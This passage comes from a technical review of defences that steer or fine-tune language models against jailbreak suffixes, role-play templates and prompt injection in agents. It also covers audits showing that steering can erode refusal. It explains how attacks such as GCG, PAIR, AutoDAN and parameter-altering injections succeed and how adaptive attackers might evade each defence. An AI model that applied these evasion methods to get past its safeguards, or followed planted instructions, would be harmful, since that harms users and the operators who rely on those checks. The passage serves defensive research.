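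The measured loss of usefulness was small. With AdLIRA, neither of the larger models refused any of the benign test requests, and MMLU accuracy changed by −0.2 points on Gemma 2 9B and +2.2 on Llama. The smaller Gemma 2 2B lost 5.9 points on MMLU and refused 3.1% of benign requests. The benign requests came from the same collection as the training data. The OR-Bench results for ReFAT suggest that harmless prompts from elsewhere, chosen to sound dangerous, would be a harder test.

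### Rotating the refusal direction

The easiest suffix attack reuses suffixes someone else has already found. Many companies build products on the same few open models, so a suffix that works on one copy tends to work on the others. In *Locking it down*, Vörös describes a defence by the security company Sophos against this reuse. He presented it at a conference in October 2025, according to Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025). He calls it salting, after the practice of adding a random string to each password before a website scrambles and stores it, so that attackers can't use one precomputed table against every site.

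Salting fine-tunes the model on a mixture of ordinary conversations and harmful prompts. The loss has the usual language-modelling term, which preserves both helpful answers and refusals, and a penalty when the activations of harmful prompts line up with the original refusal direction $r^*$. Such a loss has the general form

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \cos\big(h^{(l)}, r^*\big),$$

where the sum covers the layers that line up most strongly with the direction, 16 to 20 in both models tested. The aim is for the model to keep refusing while representing refusal differently. Like ReFAT, the method assumes that a single direction governs refusal, but it moves the direction instead of teaching the model to do without it.

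Vörös tested salting with 300 GCG jailbreaks per model, all of which had worked on the original model. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. MMLU accuracy barely changed, but he gives no figures for over-refusal. Part of the drop in jailbreak success would have happened anyway, because the rate started at 100% and could only fall, and GCG suffixes are finely tuned to the model they were made for. Ordinary fine-tuning or a new system prompt was enough to lower the rate to between 40% and 60% on Llama-2-7B. The harmful prompts used in training and testing also both came from AdvBench, and Vörös doesn't say whether he kept them separate.

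The experiment does not test new suffixes optimised against the salted model. GCG needs only the model's own gradients, so it can run on the salted model as it did on the original. Vörös suspects that salting inverts the refusal direction, so that the old suffixes now push the model towards refusal. If so, a new search would push the model the other way. A password salt has the same limit, since it makes precomputed tables useless without making any single password harder to guess.

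Salting could still help a company that keeps its modified weights secret, because an attacker would have to work on some other copy. But unlike a password salt, which is random and different for each user, this penalty pushes every copy of a model away from the same direction. If two companies salt the same model with the same recipe, their refusal directions may well end up close together, and an attacker could salt his own copy and optimise suffixes on that. Researchers could measure how much protection the secrecy provides by training several copies with different random seeds and testing whether suffixes newly optimised on one copy transfer to the others.

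## Experiments that steer a model while it runs

Steering does not change a model's weights, so a developer can adjust or remove the defence without retraining. The defences below were all tested by their own designers, who let an attacker use gradients from the steered model in only two cases.

### Why one fixed strength fails

The simplest steering defence adds the refusal direction to every activation with the same strength. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the projection onto this direction reaches 2, and that a jailbreak has a projection of −1 and a harmless prompt has a projection of 0. A strength of 3 raises the jailbreak to 2 and the harmless prompt to 3, so the model refuses both. A strength below 2 lets the model answer the harmless prompt, but it leaves the jailbreak below 1, so the model answers that too. No fixed strength makes the model refuse only the jailbreak, because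 adding the same amount to both projections always leaves the harmless prompt's higher.

Real jailbreaks sit below harmless prompts for some attacks but not others. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured positions along a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, with zero at the average harmful request that the model answers. Ordinary harmless prompts averaged −51. Successful prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, averaged −75, so they have the problem in the example. Successful GCG suffixes averaged −26, closer to refusal than the harmless prompts, so a fixed push has a better chance against them.

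Their comparison of defences is consistent with this. Jailbreak Antidote, an earlier defence with a fixed strength, stopped at least 94% of GCG prompts on all three models, but the undefended models already stopped 60% to 90% of them, so the suffixes weren't strong. On Gemma 2 9B, it stopped 98% of the GCG prompts but only 6% of those from AIM, a role-play template, which is no better than no defence. With Jailbreak Antidote, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the models answered fell by about 3 percentage points.

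### Setting the strength from the prompt

AdaSteer, the defence that Zhao and colleagues propose, calculates a strength for each prompt from its position $p_R$ along the refusal direction:

$$\lambda_r = w_r\,p_R + b_r.$$

The slope $w_r$ is negative, so prompts further from refusal get a stronger push. In the invented example, the rule $\lambda_r = 1 - 2p_R$ gives the jailbreak a strength of 3 and the harmless prompt a strength of 1. They end up at 2 and 1, and the model refuses only the jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues call this relation the rejection law. They fit it by recording how much steering each answered harmful request needs before the model refuses. (They describe the fit as logistic regression, but the formula is a straight line.)

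This rule can't separate a jailbreak from a harmless prompt at the same position, and it does nothing useful for suffixes that sit closer to refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, it gives GCG suffixes an average strength of 0.08, about the same as it gives harmless prompts. AdaSteer therefore measures a second position, $p_H$, along the direction from answered harmful requests to answered harmless ones. The second rule, the harmfulness law, sets the strength of a push towards answering:

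$$\lambda_c = w_c\,p_H + b_c.$$

Zhao and colleagues fit this one on harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. It gives GCG suffixes an average strength of 0.01 and harmless prompts between 0.22 and 0.32. For suffixes, then, the second measurement contributes most to distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

With $d_R$ and $d_H$ for the two directions, the full edit is

$$h' = h + \lambda_r\, d_R + \lambda_c\, d_R\,(d_R^\top d_H).$$

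The bracket is a single number, so both pushes in AdaSteer's formula lie along $d_R$, even though the method uses two directions. If $d_R = (1, 0)$ and $d_H = (-0.5, 2)$, the second push is $\lambda_c$ times $(-0.5, 0)$, which points opposite to the first. This would explain why replacing the second vector with a reversal of the first made little difference to the results. On Gemma 2 9B, the replacement raised the share of attacks stopped from 86% to 91%, though answer quality fell slightly.

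The table gives the main results as percentages, as judged by GPT-4o. The seven attacks include GCG, role-play, ciphers and translation. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest.

| Model | Seven attacks stopped, undefended | AdaSteer | GCG stopped, undefended | AdaSteer | Harmless prompts answered, undefended | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 91.9 | 60 | 90 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
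| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 91.7 | 88 | 92 | 95.0 | 91.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 | 85.9 | 90 | 86 | 86.3 | 92.8 |

(The paper prints 38.14 for the first figure, but its seven results average 44.57.)

AdaSteer stopped far more attacks overall, and on two of the models it also reduced over-refusal. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's 48% to 50% of the time, so the steered models stayed about as useful. Without the push towards answering, Llama answered only 74% of the harmless prompts. But most of the gain in stopping attacks comes from attacks other than suffixes. Against GCG, AdaSteer helped substantially only on Llama, and Jailbreak Antidote, which uses a fixed steering strength, did better on all three models. Every GCG rate is an even percentage, which suggests a test of 50 prompts, so the 4-point differences on Qwen and Gemma probably amount to two prompts each.

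Because the strengths depend on two measurements, an attacker has two new things to manipulate. A suffix that made a harmful request look harmless along $d_H$ would cause part of the defence to push the model towards answering. Zhao and colleagues don't report adapting any attack to exploit this, and a later independent test with such an attack broke AdaSteer.

### Choosing the vector with sparse features

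A defender can also keep the steering strength fixed and look for a better vector to add. The average difference between two groups of activations includes everything that differs between them, including topic and style, so adding it can disturb unrelated behaviour. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, try to separate these components before adding a vector.

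A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is called a feature, and the smallest autoencoder in the study has about 65,000. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, which tends to give each feature a narrower meaning than a coordinate of $h$ has.

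Their method, CC-Delta, runs the same harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak template, and compares the features at the tokens of the request. It uses a statistical test to find features that shift consistently between the two, and ranks them by the size of the median shift relative to its spread. Let $\Delta$ be the average shift and $m$ a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected features. The defence adds $\alpha\Delta$ to those features, converts the result back into an activation, and restores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Since the conversion back is linear apart from a constant, all of this reduces to

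$$h' = h + \alpha\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}(m \odot \Delta).$$

Suppose CC-Delta selects one feature, which averages 4 in plain requests and 1 in jailbreaks, and that feature's column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The shift is 3, so with $\alpha = 1$ the defence adds (1.8, 2.4) to every activation, whatever the prompt. CC-Delta is therefore still fixed steering, and it uses the features only to choose the vector.

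Suffixes leave the activations at the request's tokens unchanged, so this way of choosing features can't learn from them and has to learn from templates that put text before the request. The tests don't include optimised suffixes either. Of the thirteen attacks, six are templates, six rewrite the request, and one is PAIR. The vector may still weaken suffixes, but these experiments don't show that it does.

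Assogba and colleagues found that CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than a vector of averaged activations on the attacks they tested. This held for all four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and for attacks excluded from training. It also held against PAIR, although PAIR isn't tailored to the defence. LAT made three of the four models safer than CC-Delta could, but a developer can't adjust LAT's strength after training.

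Steering mainly weakened the models' ability to follow precise instructions, such as a required format or length. This ability fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, while general knowledge and fluency declined less. The usefulness score does not measure over-refusal, so it would not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When the researchers left out both the comparison at matching tokens and the statistical selection in one model, that model became very safe but nearly useless, which suggests that choosing the features matters more than having an autoencoder.

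### Keeping activations above a floor

A defence does less damage if it acts only when an activation leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, do this with activation capping, which applies the following rule for a direction $v$ and a floor $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0).$$

If the projection is below $\tau$, the rule raises it to $\tau$; otherwise it changes nothing. In the invented example, a floor of 2 would raise both the jailbreak and the harmless prompt to 2, and the model would refuse both. Capping therefore needs a direction along which harmless prompts already have projections near or above the floor.

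Lu and colleagues use the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how closely a model's behaviour matches its usual assistant character. To find it, they had three open models answer 240 questions as themselves and in the roles of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The axis is the average activation when the models answered as themselves minus the average when they were fully in character. Capping keeps the projection onto this axis from falling below a floor, which they set at the 25th percentile of all the projections they recorded. That floor is close to the average for normal assistant answers, so capping probably changes many of those slightly.

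Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone willing to help with a harmful request. Without a defence, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the number of harmful responses by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which would leave roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts still succeeding. The models kept their scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the floor and the layers by comparing many settings on these same measures, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

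The study doesn't report an over-refusal rate for capping. When the axis was added at a fixed strength instead, the models mostly redirected harmful questions towards harmless answers and refused only slightly more often, which is encouraging. Steering in the opposite direction made harmful answers slightly more common, and audits have found that steering for unrelated purposes can also weaken a model's safety. The study didn't test suffix attacks. A suffix optimised to produce an agreeable opening need not change the model's character, so the floor that capping sets might never take effect.

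### A learned steering field

A more flexible defence can learn a different correction for every region of activation space, but it then depends on the examples used to train it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, demonstrated this with an earlier method, AlphaSteer, on Mistral-7B. After training on GCG suffixes alone, attack success was 8.8% for GCG but averaged 32.3% for five other attacks. (All their success rates are average StrongREJECT scores, which grade how harmful and specific each answer is.)

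Their own defence trains on simulated jailbreaks instead of real ones. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and searches for vectors that change the model's behaviour strongly and consistently. Adding them to these activations often turns a refusal into a harmful answer. Of the 512 vectors found for Mistral, an average of 267 did so for any given request. As in adversarial training, the search looks for simulated jailbreaks that the current defence corrects poorly, the defence learns to correct them, and the cycle repeats.

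The defence itself is a small network that assigns a height $f(h)$ to every activation. While the model runs, the defence moves each activation uphill in a few steps of size $\eta$:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the direction and steepness of the slope at that point, so the steering varies in direction and strength with the input. Training makes $f$ high at refusals, flat around harmless activations and steep around simulated jailbreaks. Ideally, steering leaves a harmless prompt's activations unchanged and moves a jailbreak's activations up the slope until the model refuses.

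This couldn't work in the one-dimensional example. The jailbreak at −1 would have to pass the harmless prompt at 0 to reach 2, and it would stop at 0 because the ground there is flat. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a path can go around the harmless region. The attacker's best option is then a jailbreak that lands in a flat part.

The table gives the results in per cent. Over-refusal is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

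| Model | GCG success, undefended | Steered | Average of six attacks, undefended | Steered | Over-refusal, undefended | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 | 4.3 | 14.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 7.1 | 59.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 4.8 | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 23.3 |

The steering field stopped most of the attacks, including many that were not in its training data. Accuracy on three tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 4 points. But Mistral refused twelve times as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous as before, so the field is clearly not flat around them. Training used 500 prompts from OR-Bench, so over-refusal could be higher still on prompts from another source. Circuit breakers did about as well against the attacks but much worse on the harmless prompts, refusing between 36% and 83% of them.

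Chen and colleagues also ran two GCG attacks on the steered Mistral model, both designed with knowledge of the defence. The first optimised the suffix using gradients from the steered model. The second also targeted the steering by favouring suffixes whose activations land where the slope is small.

| GCG attack on Mistral-7B | Success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 63.34% |
| Fixed attack on the steered model | 7.10% |
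| Suffix optimised through the defence | 12.55% |
| Attack that also targets the steering | 15.54% |

The attacker's success rate roughly doubled when the attacker knew the defence, but it remained far below the rate for the undefended model. This is much better evidence for the defence than a test with a fixed attack, although it covers only one model and one search method.

The search may also have stopped too early. The first attack minimised only the loss for the harmful answer, which ended at 0.96. The second attack also had to keep the slope small, yet its loss for the harmful answer ended at 0.82. Without the extra constraint, the first attack should have reached a loss at least as low, so it missed better suffixes. A longer or better search would probably raise both success rates.

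### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applies steering to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent reads while working on an honest user's task. The agent should ignore the planted instruction, which may look entirely harmless, and continue with the task. In a suffix attack, by contrast, the user is the attacker and the model should refuse. Because the attacker and the correct response differ, success against one threat is weak evidence of success against the other.

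The software that runs the agent can also identify which tokens came from its tools, so CounterSteer can steer only those tokens and leave the user's words alone. A fixed strength therefore does much less harm than in the example at the start. The defence also needs no detector, which an attacker could try to fool. Tokens can't be separated this way in a jailbreak, because the request and the suffix arrive in the same message.

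Russinovich finds the direction by comparing activations from episodes where the model followed a planted instruction with episodes where it didn't. He accepts a candidate only if subtracting it makes the model follow fewer planted instructions without making it stop acting. Adding it should have the opposite effect, which he confirmed on four of the five models. (The fifth already followed every instruction in that test.) With $\hat{d}$ for the direction and $s$ for the strength at a given layer, the edit is

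$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h - s\hat{d}}{\lVert h - s\hat{d}\rVert}.$$

The division and multiplication keep the activation at its original length. For $h = (3, 4)$, $\hat{d} = (0, 1)$ and $s = 2$, the subtraction gives (3, 2), and rescaling to length 5 gives about (4.16, 2.77).

He tested the defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as handling email or payments. The table shows how often the attacker's goal succeeded, and how many tasks the steered agent completed when there was no attack, relative to the original agent.

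| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Steered | Tasks completed, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The usefulness figures depend on the task and the scoring. The figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from scoring that allows for unusual spaces and dashes in the model's output, and it drops to 85.2% under the benchmark's unmodified scoring. On a harder set of tasks, GLM-4.5-Air completed 79% as many as it did without steering. Russinovich measured how often the agents failed to act at all, rather than over-refusal. Steering didn't raise this rate in models that already sometimes failed to act, and the rate stayed below 6% in models that had never failed to act before steering.

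The adaptive tests were more thorough than those for any other defence in this section. An automated attacker rewrote the planted text over six rounds, using the steered agent's responses. Its success rate was 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without the defence. Russinovich also gave a GCG attacker the exact steering vector and gradients from the steered model, and that attacker succeeded in only 2 of 52 episodes.

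That last result is weak evidence for the defence, because the suffixes didn't help even against the undefended model. There, the planted instructions succeeded in 22 of 52 episodes with the suffixes and in 26 without them. A replay of 2,018 texts that had worked in a human red-teaming contest, none of them adapted to CounterSteer, also failed every time, but only 128 of the 2,052 replays succeeded without the defence.

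The defence is clearly weak against attacks that alter the parameters of a tool call. In these attacks, the agent makes the kind of call the user wanted but with a value the attacker supplied, such as the wrong account number in a payment. Russinovich searched through 24 wordings for each of 18 test cases. At least one wording altered a parameter in 13 cases, compared with all 18 for the undefended model. A similar search got the agent to call a tool of the attacker's choice in only 3 of 18 cases. Steering reduced the success rate of parameter attacks from 71% to 30% per attempt, so the weakness most helps an attacker who can try many wordings.

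Russinovich attributes CounterSteer's failure to timing. CounterSteer edits the tool results as the model reads them, but his probes couldn't detect that the model would use the attacker's value until it was writing that value. Steering at this later point didn't help either. Against SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model, the same search succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases. He suggests adding controls that track where each value in a tool call came from.

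### Noise on the embeddings

Randomised smoothing makes small random changes to a prompt, so it needs no steering direction. It assumes that these changes will break a finely tuned jailbreak suffix but preserve the meaning of ordinary text. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) introduces RESTA, a defence that applies the changes to embeddings. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds different random noise to the user's part of each. The model predicts the next token from each copy and outputs the most common prediction. After 20 tokens, it continues the answer from the original prompt without noise, on the assumption that an answer that begins with a refusal will remain one.

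Voting makes the more likely response even more likely. If each of the ten noisy copies independently begins to comply with probability 0.3 and otherwise refuses, the chance that at least six comply is about 5%. If the probability is 0.7, that chance is about 85%, and voting helps the attacker. The defence works only if noise breaks the attack in most of the copies.

The table gives results for Vicuna-13B as percentages. SmoothLLM is an earlier defence that changes random characters in the text instead of the embeddings. AlpacaEval measures general usefulness, and IFEval measures how often the model follows precise instructions.

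| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, light noise | not given | 50.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| RESTA, medium noise | 9 | not given | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, heavy noise | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

RESTA nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks and preserved far more general usefulness than SmoothLLM, but medium noise reduced the model's score for following precise instructions by a third. RESTA was less effective against PAIR, probably because PAIR's prompts are ordinary language and keep their meaning under noise, just as harmless prompts do. Hase and colleagues measured usefulness only on general instructions, so RESTA's effect on over-refusal is unknown.

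Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee in some settings, but not in RESTA. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only if changing a limited number of characters destroys the attack's effect. An attacker doesn't have to use a suffix that fragile, and a request rewritten in plain language can easily still work after a few characters are changed. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a more general analysis of smoothing and claims to resist adaptive attacks as well, but its method treats the model as a black box and doesn't change the embeddings.

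Hase and colleagues tested RESTA only against fixed attack prompts from a public collection. An attacker who knew about the noise could search for a suffix that works on most noisy copies of the prompt, instead of only on the clean one. Such a suffix is probably harder to find, but with one, the vote would favour the harmful response.

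## Audits of what steering does to safety

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as changing the tone, enforcing an output format or reducing needless refusals. Several audits have measured how this affects safety. In these studies, the developer chooses the steering vector and the attacker can only type text. The results also matter for defenders, because a steering defence performs the same operation with a different vector.

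### Directions that carry more than one trait

A vector built for one trait can also change others. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this for traits such as sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They built each vector by giving a model the same multiple-choice questions with two different answers, one showing the trait and one not, and averaging the difference in activations at the answer letter. They then added each vector, at several strengths and with either sign, to six open models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

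Li and colleagues tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests, both unmodified and inside two simple jailbreak templates. On unmodified requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Their opening example, in which self-awareness steering alone takes Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%, is far from typical. With the templates, increases often exceeded 30 points. Across all the tests, changes ranged from a rise of 57 points to a fall of 50. The name of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy and openness vectors generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

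Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $m$ changes the projection onto that direction as follows:

$$\hat{r}^\top(h + mv) = \hat{r}^\top h + m\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(v,\hat{r}).$$

Only a vector at right angles to $\hat{r}$ leaves the projection unchanged. In the earlier two-number example, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average harmful request has a projection of 6.4. Adding the trait vector (1, −2) at strength 1.5 lowers this to 4.9, even though the developer didn't intend to change refusal.

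To test the explanation, they compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on one of the jailbreak templates. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made the jailbreak more successful. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relation. The p-value for that model implies about nine vectors, so each correlation was probably calculated from few data points.

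The relation was steepest in the largest model. In Qwen2.5-32B, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 would raise the success rate by about 19 points per unit of strength, compared with less than 4 points in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But they didn't scale the vectors to a common length, and under the formula, longer vectors have a larger effect at the same cosine similarity. Differences in length could explain part of the trend.

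Li and colleagues also removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it to the model. This reduced the effect on jailbreaks by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the overlap doesn't fully explain the effect. On Qwen2.5-14B, the average change under one template fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. They suggest that the vectors also affect other refusal directions, or that later layers restore the removed component. Developers can therefore use the overlap as a warning sign, but subtracting the refusal component doesn't make a vector safe.

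A follow-up study, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), uses an optimiser to find the component to remove. Its method, CAST (constrained ablation for safe steering), searches for a direction $b$ whose removal from the steering vector keeps the model refusing harmful requests. The new vector must also have nearly the same effect on the intended trait as the old one, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless prompts.

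The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven scenarios. The scenarios are unmodified requests and six attacks. CAST was not trained on three of the attacks, including GCG.

| Model | Not steered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed from vector | Steered, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
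| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only modestly, as in the earlier audit. CAST brought the success rate close to or below the unsteered model's, while the vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. This is good evidence that steering for these traits can avoid most of the damage.

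Li and Kasneci describe the removed component as the part of the vector that degrades safety. However, removing only that part should return Qwen2.5-7B to its original 24.5%, not to 15.7%. Removing a direction can also give the vector a new component. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.71, 0.71)$, removing $b$ from $v$ leaves about (0.5, −0.5), which, unlike $v$, moves activations along the second coordinate. So CAST can introduce a new push towards refusal. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits in a test on Llama, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 points, although the original vector had slightly reduced them.

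### Prompts that the direction does not separate

Steering can also weaken safety even when the developer has checked that the model still refuses harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, a conference paper from March 2026, Goyal and Daumé III studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal. They compared five methods of finding a steering vector on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods included the usual difference between average activations, trained classifiers, and vectors optimised to make compliant answers more likely.

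All five methods had some built-in protection for safety. Four learned from examples of the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds the direction associated with false refusals, makes it perpendicular to the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then removes the result from the activations.

Most methods made the models answer more of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On Llama-3.2-3B, the share answered in one collection rose from 68% to as much as 100%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed steady. Goyal and Daumé III then tested the models on harmful requests, first unmodified and then preceded by 25 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. The table gives the share of responses that a safety classifier judged harmless, and the range of changes, in percentage points,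 across the five methods.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change | With jailbreak prompts, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

On plain harmful requests, safety changed little in most cases. With the jailbreak prompts, it fell for every method on every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's text gives drops of 35% to 55% relative to the unsteered model. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the damage. Adding the refusal examples to the training data made little difference to the four methods' results.

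Goyal and Daumé III propose that jailbroken requests lie close to harmless ones in activation space, so steering that makes the model answer one group also affects the other. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection onto the refusal direction is at least 2. A plain harmful request has a projection of 6, a jailbroken one that the model still refuses has 2.5, and a harmless question that sounds dangerous has 2.3. Steering that lowers every projection by 1 brings the harmless question down to 1.3, so the model answers it, as intended. The plain harmful request drops to 5 and is still refused, but the jailbroken one drops to 1.5, so the model answers it too.

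The evidence is a plot of activations at the last token in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, reduced to the two dimensions in which they vary most. Adding a jailbreak moves harmful requests markedly towards the harmless ones, and the other models show a similar pattern. The plot fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the dimensions with the most variation need not be the ones that determine refusal. A stronger test would check whether the jailbroken requests nearest the harmless ones were also the ones that steering caused the model to answer.

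The explanation would account for the limited success of partial orthogonalisation, which still reduced safety under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points. The direction it protects comes from plain harmful requests, so it may have little bearing on disguised ones. The study used fixed prompts placed before the request, so it does not show how much this kind of steering helps optimised suffixes.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested a more persistent attacker in *Steering Externalities*. They used a vector learned from harmless instructions to steer three models towards compliance, then ran PAIR and two similar attacks. The attacker couldn't see or change the steering. Attack success rose on all three models, in some cases to nearly 99%. The gain in usefulness was sometimes tiny. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 2% of harmless prompts before steering and none afterwards.

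Steering towards JSON, a structured data format, also weakened safety, although the vector came from formatting instructions alone. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes the model's output probabilities most in the first few tokens. Refusals usually open with an apology, so steering towards a different opening can make a refusal less likely. They also found that steering moves the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, which reduces the margin by which the model refuses. The JSON vector therefore seems to have both problems, an unintended second effect and a smaller margin for refusing disguised requests.

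### Strengths that take activations out of their usual range

Steering may weaken refusal even when the vector has no connection with it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Without steering, the models answered none of the requests. With random steering, harmful compliance rose to between 1% and 13%, according to the paper's revised abstract. (An earlier range of 2% to 27% still circulates.) The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the increase.

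Korznikov and colleagues set the steering strength as a multiple $c$ of the average length of an activation, and tried 1,000 random vectors on every request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time at $c = 0.75$, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time at $c = 0.5$. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1% at $c = 0.75$, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the problem.

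These pushes are large. A random vector is nearly at right angles to any activation, so adding one that is 0.75 times as long makes the activation about 1.25 times as long and turns it by about 37 degrees. Random directions barely overlap with the refusal direction, so the push along that direction is typically only about 1% of the activation's length. The overall size of the push is therefore a more likely cause than accidental overlap with the refusal direction.

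The effect also depended on steering strength. For a single test request, compliance on Llama-3.1-8B reached 18% when the added vector was twice as long as the average activation. On Falcon3-7B, it peaked at 3% with a shorter vector, because stronger steering made the answers incoherent. Steering in early and middle layers harmed safety more than steering in late ones. Korznikov and colleagues infer that steering disrupts how the model arrives at a refusal. However, they chose the strengths by MMLU accuracy rather than by how far the activations had moved from normal ones. Rescaling each steered activation to its original length would help show whether the abnormal length matters or only the change in direction.

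They also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the most harmful had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity", and cosine similarities near zero with the refusal direction. On the single test request, steering with features produced 1 to 4 percentage points more compliance than steering with random vectors, but average compliance over all 100 requests was again 4.6%. It is therefore doubtful that interpretable features are more dangerous than random vectors, though the two tests used different layers.

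Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request. A high count is expected, because an average of 4.6% over 100 requests is between four and five harmful answers per feature. If every feature had been equally likely to produce them, about 99% would have produced at least one. For developers, the more useful finding is that the results were hard to predict. The worst feature produced harmful answers to 35 requests, and success in one category of harm was a poor predictor of success in another. Testing a vector on a handful of harmful requests could easily miss the ones it makes the model answer.

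These results don't contradict the strong correlations in the audit by Li and colleagues. The trait vectors in that audit overlapped with refusal to different degrees, and the degree of overlap predicted large changes under jailbreak templates. Random vectors and sparse features had almost no overlap with refusal and caused smaller, scattered failures on plain requests. A vector can cause both kinds of failure, which may partly explain why removing its refusal component left most of the effect.

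### Whether steering towards refusal is different

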